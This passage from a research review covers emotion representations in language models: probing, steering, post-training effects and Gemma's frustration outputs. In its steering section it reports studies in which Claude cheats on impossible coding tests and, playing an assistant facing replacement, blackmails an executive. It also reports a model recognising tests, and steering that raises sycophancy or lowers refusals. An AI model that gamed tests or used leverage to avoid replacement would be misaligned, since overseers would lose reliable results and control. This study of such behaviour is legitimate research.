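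This comparison assumes that each vector represents the same thing in both models. If the base model's direction for "gloomy" were 30 degrees away from the probe, the probe would measure only 87 per cent of its strength (cos 30°), and post-training would appear to raise gloominess even if only the direction had changed. Hollowell's finding that tuning preserves the similarities between emotions in Gemma doesn't rule this out, because rotating all the vectors together would also preserve those similarities. A stronger test would extract a separate set of vectors from the base model and compare both sets on the same prompts.

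Hollowell made a similar comparison in Gemma 2, using the tuned model's probes on 500 neutral dialogues. The base and tuned models' readings correlated above 0.99 at every size, but much of that agreement came from each model's average activation, which contributes to every reading. With the average subtracted, the correlation was 0.83 for the 2B models, −0.12 for the 9B models and 0.95 for the 27B models. A few highly variable dimensions caused the disagreement at 9B. Two models' readings can therefore correlate highly despite considerable differences between them.

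The effect of post-training also varies between models. In Gemma 2 27B, it lowered the readings for "reflective", "nostalgic" and "guilty" and raised those for "resigned", "docile" and "nervous". In Claude, it raised the reading for "reflective".

### Distress-like outputs in Gemma

In a later generation of Gemma, the effects of post-training are visible in the model's output. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models from seven families a task and repeatedly told them that their answers were wrong. Many of the tasks were number puzzles with no solution. Others were factual questions, requests for opinions or prompts from real users. Conversations lasted three to eight turns, and the rejections were neutral, disappointed, sarcastic or aggressive. The researchers collected 4,000 responses per model and had Claude Sonnet 4 score each for frustration from 0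 to 10, where 5 or more counts as high. A second model rescored 260 of them and was within one point of the first score 78 per cent of the time.

In the eight-turn puzzles, Gemma 3 27B expressed high frustration in more than 70 per cent of conversations. Every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families did so in less than 1 per cent. Gemma's average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth, and its worst replies lapsed into capital letters and crying emoji. Gemini 2.5 Flash also criticised itself at length but remained coherent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used nothing stronger than words like "ugh" and "argh".

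To find out whether this tendency came from pretraining, Soligo and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo. Base models aren't trained to hold conversations, so the researchers had every model continue replies that were already started. They took 20 highly frustrated replies from Gemma, cut each off partway and had Claude paraphrase the opening to remove Gemma's style. Each model wrote 50 continuations of every opening. The base models behaved fairly similarly, and none had an average frustration score above 1.5 on number puzzles.

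Post-training then increased frustration in Gemma and reduced it in Qwen and OLMo. When the opening stopped after 20 tokens, before any emotional language, the tuned Gemma expressed high frustration in 6 per cent of continuations, compared with 2 per cent for its base model and none for the tuned Qwen and OLMo. These percentages come from only ten puzzle openings, and the gap is far smaller than in full conversations, where the user keeps rejecting the answers. The direction of the difference is still evidence that Gemma's post-training amplified the behaviour. The researchers had no access to the details of that training, so they can't say which part was responsible.

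Reassuring prompts reduced Gemma's frustration, but 10.5 per cent of its responses still showed high frustration. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely and the other less likely, worked better. The researchers used the reassuring prompts to get calm replies, removed the reassurance, and paired the calm replies with 280 frustrated ones to the same puzzles. One pass through these pairs cut high-frustration responses from 35 to 0.3 per cent across the evaluations, including on questions unlike the training puzzles. Scores on tests of mathematics, reasoning and emotional understanding did not fall. Training Gemma just to imitate 650 calm responses did not work.

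The retraining is better at preventing a spiral of frustration than at stopping one that has already begun. When the retrained model continued an extremely frustrated reply from partway through, 38 per cent of its continuations still showed high frustration.

Training against emotional language could also teach a model to hide a representation that still affects its behaviour. Two results suggest that this didn't happen in Gemma. Retraining only layers 30 to 35 worked nearly as well as retraining all of them, while retraining only from layer 40 onwards did not work, so the effective change occurs before the last stages of producing words. A measure of emotion in the middle layers also fell, even when the retrained model read highly frustrated text. Neither result establishes what the original outputs reflected, which Soligo and colleagues say could be coherent internal states, role-play or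 patterns of frustration learned from the training data.

### Reward and valence

Unlike DPO, which trains a model on preferences for one reply over another, reinforcement learning lets a model try actions and makes the rewarded ones more likely. Okawa and colleagues expected it to help models recognise surprise, because both involve prediction errors. In Mistral-7B, reinforcement learning on social tasks such as negotiation raised accuracy on surprise from 20.0 to 33.3 per cent. The test set has only 60 surprise scenarios, so this is a gain of eight. The gain could also come from the content of the negotiations rather than from prediction errors.

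In *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) trained models to find their way through a maze of emoji chosen to have no obvious emotional associations (a card index, a triangular ruler and a receipt). A model gained 20 points for reaching one kind of tile, lost 10 for reaching another, and lost 0.1 for each ordinary step. They then averaged the trained model's activations for choices that led to each kind of tile. To get a reward vector, they took the average for the reward tile and subtracted the average for the other two kinds. They calculated a punishment vector the same way.

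The punishment vector favoured words for failure and impossibility and aligned with negative emotion concepts, and the reward vector did the reverse. Pleasant emotion concepts separated clearly from unpleasant ones along the axis between the two vectors. The effects persisted when Han and colleagues changed which emoji earned the reward, so they don't come from hidden associations with the ruler or card index emoji. The researchers call this a functional welfare axis, meaning an estimate of how well the system is doing relative to its goals, and do not claim that the model experiences anything.

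They also argue that the axis exists before the maze training. Vectors for the same tiles show little of this structure in the model before this training, as expected, since it had not been trained to treat a card index as bad. But adding the trained model's punishment vector to the earlier model's activations makes the earlier model describe itself more negatively, express doubt about its answers and keep retracing its steps. Similar effects appear in models that have had only pretraining. The maze training therefore seems to connect the tiles to a direction that the model already had. It is less certain whether the model uses that direction to track its own success before the maze training, since a model can react to an added vector that it rarely produces by itself.

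Reward may not be essential either. Most of the effects remained when Han and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of what to do.

davidafrica's *functional-wellbeing*, an unfinished replication, gives some idea of when the axis appears during training. In Qwen3-14B, the cosine similarity between the reward and punishment vectors in late layers was 0.15 after 100 training steps and −0.86 after 375, close to the −0.85 in the original study. It was −0.54 in Qwen3-4B and 0.09 in a Llama 3.1 8B model that failed to master the maze. The figure for Qwen3-4B is weaker evidence than it seems. If the average activations for the three kinds of tile were all equally far apart, the subtraction alone would produce a similarity of −0.5.

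In related work, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) constructed a "value" axis in Qwen3-8B to measure how likely the model's current strategy is to achieve its goals. Activations along it distinguish correct code from corrupted code, and steering towards low value makes the model backtrack and explore. Preference training with DPO could raise the internal value of whatever behaviour it rewarded, even the use of a particular word. Soligo and colleagues' remedy may have worked partly by raising the internal value of calm replies in Gemma, but they did not measure such an axis.

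## Whose emotion is represented, and for how long

When the probe for "gloomy" gives a high reading just before Claude replies, the gloom might belong to the user, the Assistant or somebody the user has mentioned. Sofroniew and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by writing prompts in which the people involved have different emotions. They also looked for a signal that stays active at every token while a character is in a particular state.

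### How context changes a reading

In one test, a user says they have taken some Tylenol (paracetamol) for back pain, and the researchers raised the dose from safe to life-threatening. At the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply, the reading for the "afraid" vector rose with the dose and the reading for the "calm" vector fell. Since only the dose changed, the vectors were responding to what it meant.

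In another version, the user feels "really great", is no longer in pain and wants help getting more tablets. The researchers compared doses of 1,000 mg and 8,000 mg. Early layers showed no clear difference between the digits 1 and 8, but in later layers the larger dose produced a higher reading for "terrified". This difference appeared within the cheerful user's own message, so even on a user's words, a probe may track how dangerous the situation is rather than how the user feels.

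Earlier words can also affect the emotion a model represents at later ones. In one pair of prompts, a user has been married for ten years and says things have lately been either "really hard" or "really good". Both prompts continue with the same sentence about a big anniversary party. In early layers, the reading for "happy" differed most at "hard" and "good" and hardly at all in the shared sentence. In late layers, the reading was still higher in the shared sentence when it followed "good". The gap was widest at "throwing", shrank over the rest of the sentence and was large again at the colon before the reply, where the model has to start either congratulating the couple or responding with more care.

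Negation also takes several layers to have its full effect. Whether a user said they were or were not feeling an emotion, early layers gave similar positive readings at the emotion word. By the late layers, the reading for the negated emotion had dropped to near zero. Tigges and colleagues saw a related change in GPT-2, where the sentiment reading of a negated word reversed. For a named emotion, a drop to near zero makes more sense than a reversal, because someone who isn't sad may not be happy either.

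The last of these tests used 16 short texts in which two people have different emotions and a later sentence mentions both people again. When that sentence referred to a calm friend as "her", the reading for "calm" was low in early layers and rose in later ones, while the reading for the other person's emotion stayed low. Because "her" has no emotional tone of its own, the model must have stored which emotion belonged to which person and retrieved the right one.

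### From the user's message to the reply

A user with good news usually gets a cheerful answer, so a high reading for "happy" could reflect the user's emotion or the Assistant's. To separate the two, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts that call for a different tone from the user's. In one, the user is sure that weeks of sharp chest pains are nothing to worry about. In another, the user complains that Claude's last answer was a waste of time. Readings at the end of the user's message barely correlated with readings at the colon after "Assistant" (0.11). The reading for "loving" rose at the colon for all eight prompts, including the complaint.

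The researchers then had Claude write the first 20 tokens of each reply and averaged the readings over them. These averages correlated at 0.87 with the readings at the colon and at 0.59 with the readings at the end of the user's message. By the colon, the model has apparently prepared much of the reply's emotional tone.

Eight prompts is a small sample, and the same probes measured both the colon and the reply. A probe such as "loving", which tends to read high whenever the Assistant is about to speak, would raise the correlation without predicting anything about a particular reply. The system card (a developer's report on testing a model) that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 includes a more independent comparison. Anthropic asked the model 450 questions about its own circumstances and used another language model to judge the emotion in its replies. The correlations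 between the probe readings and these judgements ranged from 0.18 for calm to 0.46 for valence. The questions were all on related subjects, which probably reduced the range of emotions and so lowered the correlations. Even so, a probe reading is an imprecise guide to the emotion a reader would find in the text.

Some of the disagreements came from replies that describe an emotion without expressing it. In one, the model wrote about "something that functions like resistance" and said it wasn't exactly distress. The judge gave the reply 1.2 out of 10 for expressing the emotion, but the reading for concepts related to depression was two standard deviations above its average.

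### The present speaker and the other speaker

To study conversations more systematically, Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude write dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, assigning each speaker a random emotion. They computed separate vectors for the human's emotion and the assistant's emotion, once from activations on the human's turns and once from activations on the assistant's turns.

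The model distinguishes between the present speaker's emotions and the other speaker's, whichever of them is the Assistant. The vector for the human's anger during the human's turns resembled the vector for the assistant's anger during the assistant's turns. Likewise, the vector for the human's anger during the assistant's turns resembled the vector for the assistant's anger during the human's turns. The vector for the human's anger differed depending on who was speaking, which would not happen if the model kept one representation for users' emotions and another for the Assistant's.

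The vectors for the present speaker's emotions are nearly at right angles to those for the other speaker's, so the model can represent both people's emotions at the same token without confusing them. Suppose anger in the present speaker is the direction (1, 0) and anger in the other speaker is (0, 1). While the Assistant calmly answers a furious user, the activation might be (0, 1), which scores 0 for an angry Assistant and 1 for an angry user. Both sets of vectors arrange the 171 emotions much as the vectors from stories do, but the story vectors are closer in direction to the present speaker's.

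Sofroniew and colleagues got very similar vectors when they replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with generic names, and when they presented the dialogue as a story that the Assistant tells. They found no emotion vector reserved for the Assistant. This fits the evidence that the vectors come largely from pretraining, when the model learns to predict many characters and has no particular one to play. They can't rule out a representation specific to the Assistant that their method missed. Other researchers have since found a pain direction that responds to harm aimed at the model.

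The vectors for the other speaker's emotions also seem to include a reaction to that speaker's emotion. The researchers steered Claude with both kinds of vector as it answered the greeting "Hi, Claude." The present speaker's "afraid" vector made Claude plead for help, while the other speaker's made it tell the user that they were safe. The other speaker's "angry" vector made it apologise. For some of the other speaker's vectors, the table lists the most similar vectors for the present speaker, with cosine similarities in brackets.

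| Other speaker's emotion | Most similar vectors for the present speaker |
|---|---|
| Angry | Sorry (0.36), guilty (0.34), docile (0.33) |
| Afraid | Valiant (0.27), paranoid (0.25), vigilant (0.22) |
| Proud | Amazed (0.29), surprised (0.29), thankful (0.27) |
| Nervous | Impatient (0.33), grumpy (0.32), irritated (0.30) |
| Happy | Astonished (0.30), disgusted (0.29), horrified (0.27) |

Apologising to an angry person or being brave for a frightened one is easy to recognise as a reaction, but disgust at a happy person is harder to explain that way, and all the similarities are modest. Across all the emotions, high arousal in one speaker tended to go with low arousal in the other (correlation −0.47), but valence showed no such pattern (0.07). The researchers suggest that the model may have learned how people calm or encourage each other. They also point out that Claude may have written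 some combinations of emotions less convincingly, for example by making an assistant sound a little apologetic towards an angry user whatever its assigned emotion. If so, the vectors would partly reflect how Claude tends to write conversations.

### The search for a lasting state

Sofroniew and colleagues explain that when Claude writes a story, the story vectors track the character's emotions for a while and may return to Claude's own at the end. By contrast, a person who has had bad news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence.

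The cause might be the way the researchers made the vectors, since characters in the training stories display their emotions. They therefore generated dialogues with a preamble stating what a speaker feels, and varied whether the speaker's words show that emotion. They trained one classifier, across all these kinds of dialogue, to identify which of 15 emotions the speaker had from activations on the speaker's turns (chance is 6.7 per cent). The table gives the results for dialogues not used in training.

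| What the speaker does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71% |
| Hides it and displays a different one | 76% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 39% |
| Tells a story whose characters have a different emotion | 76% |
| Discusses someone else who has a different emotion | 83% |

Sofroniew and colleagues concluded that the classifier had probably learned quirks of the generated dialogues, so these figures may not show that the model represents a speaker's emotion even when it is irrelevant to the conversation. When they ran the classifier on a large collection of ordinary documents, its activations were very low, and the passages with the highest activations had little recognisable emotional content.

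The differences in accuracy support that conclusion. For the neutral topics, the researchers generated only the preamble and attached it to dialogues unrelated to the emotion. In the other conditions, a language model wrote the speaker's words after being told what the speaker felt, and it may have left traces of that emotion in the text. Accuracy was lowest for the neutral topics, where such traces were least likely, but it was still nearly six times the rate expected from guessing. Some information from the preamble therefore probably reaches later tokens.

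Attention offers an explanation that doesn't require a lasting state. At each token, an attention head computes a key, which works like a label, and a value, which holds the content. At later tokens, the head computes a query, compares it with the earlier keys, and copies the values whose keys match best. If a text says Cameron is desperate, the model can keep this information at the tokens where it first appeared and retrieve it when Cameron has to make a decision. The texts about two people show this kind of retrieval at the word "her". When the Assistant seems concerned throughout a conversation, the model may likewise be retrieving the same information repeatedly.

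Apart from the words themselves, only attention carries information from one token to later ones, so even an emotion present at every token would depend on attention to renew it each time. It is uncertain whether the model does this continuously or only when the emotion matters for the next few words. The results favour the latter, but a continuous signal could exist in a form that a weighted sum can't detect. Brains, unlike transformers, have no complete record of earlier activity to consult, so they rely on ongoing activity and chemical signals to maintain a mood. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore suggest that persistence may be the wrong criterion of emotion for a transformer.

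*Decoding Emotion in the Deep* doesn't necessarily contradict them, though it may appear to. Its probes, which were small neural networks, could detect the initial emotional tone of a conversation for hundreds of tokens afterwards in Qwen3 and Llama models. But a reply to a grieving user will probably continue to deal with grief, so retrieving the user's emotion would help the model throughout the reply. Detecting an emotion at many tokens therefore doesn't show that it has become the Assistant's own or that it would survive a change of subject.

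*The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026) assumes that a model does not preserve the emotional state that accompanied earlier processing, and describes a system meant to supply one artificially. The system compares the current context with stored contexts at an early layer. When it finds a match, it adds the associated emotion vector at a late layer.

### Emotions that a speaker hides

In 21,000 of the dialogues, a speaker feels one emotion and displays another. In one, Cameron has just missed a promotion and is desperate about medical bills, but discusses the news calmly with a colleague. As part of their search for a lasting state, Sofroniew and colleagues computed a vector for each hidden emotion, which they had expected might represent what the speaker felt.

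In ordinary documents, however, the vector for hidden anger was most active where people said things like "I am not angry" in situations that might well anger them. Steering with the vector for hidden fear made a character whose life was threatened insist that he wasn't afraid of anything, while subtracting the usual fear vector made him sound glad to be asked. The researchers call the new vectors "emotion deflection" vectors because they seem to represent avoiding or denying an emotion that the situation implies. They are nearly at right angles to the story vectors for the same emotions.

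The anger deflection vector was active in Claude's calm replies to users who called it useless or stupid, while the usual anger vector was not. The deflection vector was inactive when users described injustices such as a neighbour beating his children. A model could produce these activations just by recognising where anger would be expected and writing a reply without any, so they don't show that Claude is secretly angry about insults. The researchers can't explain why the deflection vectors also responded to some warm compliments, and the vectors for hidden positive emotions were hard to interpret.

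### Readings in ordinary transcripts

All these tests used texts written for the purpose. To study the vectors in more realistic conversations, Sofroniew and colleagues applied the probes to more than 6,000 transcripts from evaluations of Claude. For each emotion, they examined the 50 transcripts with the highest average reading on the Assistant's turns, so their examples illustrate strong readings but can't be used to estimate how common such readings are.

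In one transcript, a user asks about payment terms in a contract but hasn't attached it. The reading for "surprised" is low during the request and jumps when the Assistant notes in its reasoning that it can't see a file. In another, a user wants a mobile game to hold the attention of young, low-income players who already spend heavily on its games of chance. The reading for "angry" stays high while the Assistant lists the harms, and falls as it refuses and offers other help. During a long programming session, "desperate" rises and "happy" falls when the Assistant notices that it has used 501,000 tokens and still has work to do.

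The missing contract is the clearest of these cases, because nothing in the user's message is surprising until the Assistant looks for the file. The request about the game is harder to interpret because the Assistant's reasoning at that point is about exploiting vulnerable people, and a vector for anger might respond to that subject whoever was discussing it. When a user asked for a monologue by a fictional AI that develops its own goals, the reading for "guilty" was high throughout, although the Assistant was only following the user's request. A strong reading on the Assistant's turn may therefore reflect a character's emotion or the subject matter.

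Transcripts from Claude's training show a similar pattern. Most of the strong readings came from role-play or emotional material in the prompt. Only some seemed to concern the Assistant's own situation, as when "panicked" became active after a search for a username needed for the task returned no results.

### Readings from later models

Anthropic has continued to take such readings from newer models. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, it repeats that the probes apply to any character and mostly reflect the current context and the coming reply, and it does not treat them as evidence for or against experience. For most of the models it tested, the sadness reading before the reply was about as high for questions about the model's own circumstances, such as its lack of legal rights, as for messages from distressed users. Mythos Preview's sadness reading was clearly lower for questions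 about itself.

Rewording those questions positively made little difference, lowering the sadness reading from 0.014 to 0.007. In one example, valence was higher while the model read the positive version, but the difference had disappeared by the token before the reply. A different framing had more effect on a later model, Mythos 5. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos*, Anthropic found higher readings for joy and tranquillity, and lower ones for sadness and fear, when the question came with an introduction from the company's model welfare team. These readings are hard to treat as a measure of a settled mood because they depend on who is asking.

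Some readings from Mythos Preview stay high for a long time. In a rare fault called answer thrashing, the model repeatedly tries to write one word and produces another. Anthropic averaged 40 cases and found that readings for "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" rose at the first error, stayed high while the problem lasted and returned to normal when the model recovered. In a much longer episode, a tool returned no output 847 times in a row. The reading for "frustrated" peaked during the early attempts, "desperate" rose gradually, and "sorry" rose near the end as the model drafted and redrafted an apology.

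The slow rise in "desperate" looks more like a human mood than anything in the short prompts, but it could also be a series of repeated reactions. The model's difficulties lasted as long as the high readings, and it kept writing about them, even labelling one piece of code a "desperate hack". Anthropic also averaged the readings over 2,000 tokens at a time, which would turn a series of short bursts into a smooth curve. To test whether the state lasts, researchers could interrupt the failing task with an unrelated question and see whether "desperate" stays high while the model answers it.

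## What changes when emotion representations are altered

Several groups have tested whether steering emotion representations changes a model's preferences and behavior. Probing alone can't show this, because a reading for "desperate" can rise over hundreds of failed tool calls whether or not the pattern affects what the model does next. Researchers can also make a model's text sound angry or cheerful by adding emotion vectors or amplifying circuits, but emotions in people also affect what they want and how they act.

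### Preferences between activities

Sofroniew and colleagues wrote a list of 64 activities, some appealing and some harmful, and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between the activities in each pair, in both orders (64 × 63 = 4,032 questions). They converted the choices into Elo scores, the rating used in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583.

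The researchers then asked Claude how it would feel about each activity and took emotion readings at the words describing it. Activities with higher scores tended to have higher readings for "blissful" (correlation 0.71) and lower ones for "hostile" (−0.74). To test whether the vectors contribute to the preferences, they added a vector at the descriptions of half the activities, left the rest unchanged and repeated the comparisons. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. If the scores follow the usual chess scale, an activity previously level with another would be chosen over it 77 per cent of the time after "blissful" was added and 15 per cent of the time after "hostile" was added.

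The researchers steered the model with 35 emotion vectors. The more closely a vector's readings had followed Claude's preferences, the more steering with that vector changed those preferences (correlation 0.85). This is good evidence that the probes detect something that can affect Claude's choices. But the 35 results are not independent, because the vectors differ mainly in valence. A general tendency to prefer whatever the model represents as pleasant could produce most of the pattern.

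The vectors were also large, at half the typical length of an activation. Adding the "hostile" vector to the activations for the words "format data into tables" might change how the model represents the activity, as well as how strongly it prefers it.

### Cheating and blackmail

To study behavior, Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. One task was to write a function that sums a list of numbers, and a test required it to sum 100,000 numbers in a fifth of the time Python's built-in function takes. The numbers in the test lists happened to be evenly spaced, and a simple formula sums such a list almost instantly. Claude could pass by writing a function that checked whether the first ten numbers were evenly spaced and then applied the formula. That function would return a wrong total, without warning, for a list that was evenly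 spaced only at the start.

Over the seven tasks, Claude cheated about 70 per cent of the time when the researchers added the "desperate" vector and about 5 per cent when they subtracted it, both at a strength of 0.1 (a tenth of the typical length of an activation). The "calm" vector had the opposite effect. Claude cheated about 10 per cent of the time when they added it and about 65 per cent when they subtracted it.

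The researchers also used a scenario in which Claude plays Alex, an AI assistant at a company. Alex learns from emails that a new system will soon replace it and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the change, is having an affair. They ran this test on an earlier snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the finished model recognised the scenario as a test too often to blackmail anyone. The table gives results at a strength of 0.05.

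| Steering | Cheats on the list task | Blackmails Kyle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 22% |
| "Desperate" added | 100% | 72% |
| "Calm" subtracted | 100% | 66% |
| "Desperate" subtracted | 0% | 0% |
| "Calm" added | 0% | 0% |

The two ways of increasing cheating affected the text differently. With "calm" subtracted, Claude interrupted itself in capital letters and asked whether it was supposed to cheat. It cheated just as often on this task with "desperate" added, but its reasoning showed no clear signs of emotion, so someone reading only the text would have had no reason to suspect anything resembling desperation.

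What people tend to do when they feel an emotion predicts the effects on blackmail better than the emotion's place on Russell's circle, which plots valence and arousal. Valence doesn't explain the results, because adding "happy" and adding "sad" both reduced the blackmail rate. Arousal doesn't seem to explain them either. "Desperate" and "nervous" are both unpleasant and agitated, but subtracting "desperate" reduced blackmail while subtracting "nervous" increased it. With "nervous" subtracted, Claude wrote confidently and expressed few moral reservations, whereas an unsteered Claude usually expressed some concern about the ethics even when it chose blackmail.

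A lower rate of blackmail isn't always an improvement. When the researchers added "angry", blackmail peaked at a strength of only 0.025. At 0.1, Claude angrily told the whole company about the affair instead of using it as leverage over Kyle, which didn't count as blackmail. Subtracting "calm" at a strength of 0.1 often had the same result.

Vectors with no obvious connection to emotion can also reduce blackmail. *Disentangling Self-Preservation in Language Models* reports that adding a vector made from responses to Zen koans cut Gemma 3 27B's blackmail rate by 46 percentage points in a similar scenario. The effect of adding "calm" is therefore weak evidence that calmness in particular restrains a model. The increase under "desperate" is harder to dismiss, because blackmail takes planning and a vector that merely disrupted the model's reasoning would be unlikely to increase it.

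### Flattery, harshness and refusal

Sofroniew and colleagues also tested Claude on conversations in which users make claims that are very unlikely to be true. Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector made Claude more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell people what they want to hear. Subtracting the same vectors made it less sycophantic but harsher.

In one conversation, a user believed that their paintings predicted the future and was now scared to paint disasters. Without steering, Claude politely explained how coincidences can mislead people and suggested sealing a dated painting in front of a witness. With "loving" added, it told the user that artists often see what is coming and encouraged them to paint hopeful scenes. With "loving" subtracted, it gave much the same advice as without steering, but more bluntly. With "calm" subtracted, it swore at the user and told them in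 capital letters to see a psychiatrist.

Sun and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B along the valence and arousal axes they had fitted to 27 emotions. To measure sycophancy, they used multiple-choice questions that begin with the user's opinion. On political questions, the model chose the user's answer 78 per cent of the time without steering, 84 per cent with arousal raised and 61 per cent with it lowered. Valence had less consistent effects. Steering it in either direction made the model agree with users less often on questions about language research.

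Calm is a state of low arousal, so these results suggest that adding it should reduce sycophancy, but it increased sycophancy in Claude. The models differ, and Claude's "calm" vector represents pleasantness as well as low arousal. The two studies also use "sycophancy" for very different behaviours. In one it means giving a soothing reply to somebody with a delusion, and in the other it means choosing the same option as the user on a questionnaire.

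Arousal had a larger effect on refusals. On a set of harmful requests, Llama refused 87 per cent of the time without steering and 5 per cent of the time with arousal raised by the largest amount tested. Lowering arousal by the same amount increased refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous from 8 to 86 per cent. Steering along nine random directions changed refusal rates by no more than 3 percentage points.

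The extreme figures, including the drop in refusals of harmful requests from 87 to 5 per cent, are misleading because between 29 and 71 per cent of the text was broken when the researchers steered arousal at that strength. At two-thirds of that strength, refusals fell to 59.5 per cent. Qwen3-14B needed much stronger steering but produced almost no broken text, and its refusals ranged from 67 to 95.5 per cent, compared with 89.5 per cent without steering. Arousal steering therefore seems to affect refusal, but much less than the drop to 5 per cent suggests.

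Sun and colleagues argue that the words a model uses to refuse, such as "can't" and "sorry", are nearer the unpleasant, low-arousal end of its emotion space than words that begin a helpful answer, such as "Here". Raising arousal makes the refusal words less likely, and a reply that doesn't begin with "I can't" will probably go on to comply. In Llama, 77 per cent of refusals contained "I can't", and no compliant answers did. This explanation doesn't involve the model being in anything like an excited state.

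To test this, the researchers froze the scores of 21 such tokens at their values from the start of the reply. This cut refusals of harmful requests from 86.5 to 26 per cent, while freezing 21 random tokens changed nothing. The tokens clearly matter for refusal, but it is less clear that steering works only through them. Slightly lowering arousal raised refusals by 3.5 points in the normal model (from 86.5 to 90 per cent) and by 18 points even with the tokens frozen (from 26 to 44 per cent). This may be because steering had already altered the scores before the researchers froze them.

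### Acting on a state that left no words

Steering that changes a model's words also changes the text the model reads next. Claude's panicked sentences about its replacement, for example, could themselves have made blackmail more likely. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, designed an experiment to rule this out.

The researchers made a valence vector from short first-person passages about four pleasant states, such as contentment, and four unpleasant ones, such as dread. A model then "visited" two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, six times each, and wrote a few sentences about every visit. The researchers steered the model with this vector only during visits to one zone. They then turned steering off and asked the model which zone it would continue in. Models preferred the zone where they had received pleasant steering, but they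 had also described that zone in more pleasant terms.

In the main version, the model wrote all its descriptions without steering. Berg and Kaiser then had it reread the finished transcript and added the vector only while it processed the visits to one zone. The words were therefore identical in every condition, and the only difference was in the KV cache, the model's store of keys and values for earlier tokens.

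Preference for the steered zone is the margin ln *p*(steered zone) − ln *p*(other zone), where *p* is the probability the model gives to each zone's name. The effect of the hidden trace is the margin after a steered reading minus the margin after an ordinary one. For example, if the two names are equally likely after an ordinary reading but have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 after a steered one, the margin rises from 0 to ln 3, an effect of 1.10. In five of seven open models, this effect rose with the dose of pleasant steering and fell with unpleasant steering. It was not robust in Qwen3-32B or Gemma 3 27B.

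Random directions of the same length had much smaller effects, centred near zero. Directions for other contrasts, such as indoor and outdoor or fast and slow, also had smaller effects than valence. When Berg and Kaiser asked which zone the model would rather avoid, the effect reversed in every model that had shown it. If steering had merely made one name more conspicuous, the model would have chosen that name in answer to both questions. Most models could also still repeat their first description of a zone word for word, so steering had not simply disrupted their recall of the text.

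These results bear on the search for a lasting emotional state because the models could not have recovered the valence from the words, so the cache must have held it until the choice. But the valence seems to be associated more with the zone than with the model. When Berg and Kaiser rewrote the visits as those of a person called Maya, steering her visits affected the model's own choice about as much as steering its own visits had (the ratios were 1.08, 1.01 and 0.99 in three models). It also affected the model's predictions about Sam, who had never been to either zone.

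The researchers compared versions of OLMo 2 32B from different stages of its training to find out when this behaviour develops. The effect was nearly absent in the base model, small after the model had learned from example conversations, and close to its final size after direct preference optimisation. The valence vector hardly changed between stages. Preference training therefore appears to have connected an existing representation of valence to choice, much as the maze training of Han, Chalmers and Izmailov connected emoji to an existing axis.

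Berg and Kaiser also gave OLMo a tool that removed any active steering, without telling it what the steering did. It used the tool on about 35 per cent of turns under strong unpleasant steering, against 4 to 5 per cent under pleasant steering and 7 per cent under random directions. On one of these turns it also wrote that, as an AI, it had no personal experiences. A second tool let the model apply the steering itself. When strong pleasant steering was available, the model applied it in 13.5 per cent of conversations, not significantly more than the 10 per cent in conversations where it had not previously been steered.

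Removing a harmful state is one of the behaviours researchers look for in animals. In this experiment, however, the model's own gloomy replies were also part of its input, so it might have used the tool in response to that text. Berg and Kaiser do not claim that the model experiences the states it removes.

### A direction for pain

In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a pain direction in 25 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They wrote 100 sentences about physical, psychological, social and moral pain, and cognitive pain such as repeated failure. They also wrote 100 control sentences that each shared something with pain without describing it, such as fear, anger, bad news or a harmless bodily sensation. The pain direction is the difference between a model's average activations on the two sets, with the main patterns in the control sentences removed.

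The pain direction separated pain from the controls well in every model, including base models. How distinct it is from other unpleasant emotions depends on which sentences are subtracted to build it. The researchers subtracted sentences about negative emotion, which removed most of what pain has in common with anger or disgust, and the resulting direction had a cosine similarity of 0.21 to a direction for negative emotion. When they built both directions by comparison with neutral sentences, the similarity was 0.77.

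Tagliabue and colleagues then took readings just before the model's reply in 420 short conversations. In some, the user insulted the model, denied its personhood or kept rejecting its work. In others, the user was grieving, injured or in crisis. The table gives average readings in standard deviations above or below the mean for all 420. The researchers later added kind remarks, such as praise, as a control.

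| Conversation | Pain | Fear | Negative emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm aimed at the model | +0.43 | +0.16 | +0.23 |
| The user is suffering | −0.60 | +0.38 | +0.29 |
| Neutral | −0.35 | −0.74 | −0.79 |
| Kind remarks to the model | −0.03 | −0.65 | −0.58 |

In all 25 models, pain readings were higher for harm aimed at the model than for a user's suffering, while fear and negative emotion showed the opposite pattern on average. Part of the gap could come from the subject matter, since being insulted and having a kidney stone are different kinds of harm. Some of the insults were therefore reworded so that users aimed them at themselves ("I'm an idiot" instead of "You're an idiot"). The pain readings fell by 0.39 to 0.51, although most of the words were the same. Directions made from static word embeddings also separated the pain sentences from the controls, but they did not reproduce the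 gap between the model and the user.

Later tests by Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that this result is compatible with that of Sofroniew and colleagues, who found no emotion vector reserved for the Assistant. They swapped the roles in every conversation, so that the assistant insulted the user, and measured at the point where the user was about to reply. The gap was nearly as large as before (0.98 compared with 1.07). It also persisted when the model answered as Marie Curie, a talking dog or a teapot. It shrank to about a fifth of its size when the conversation was between two characters in a book the user was writing.

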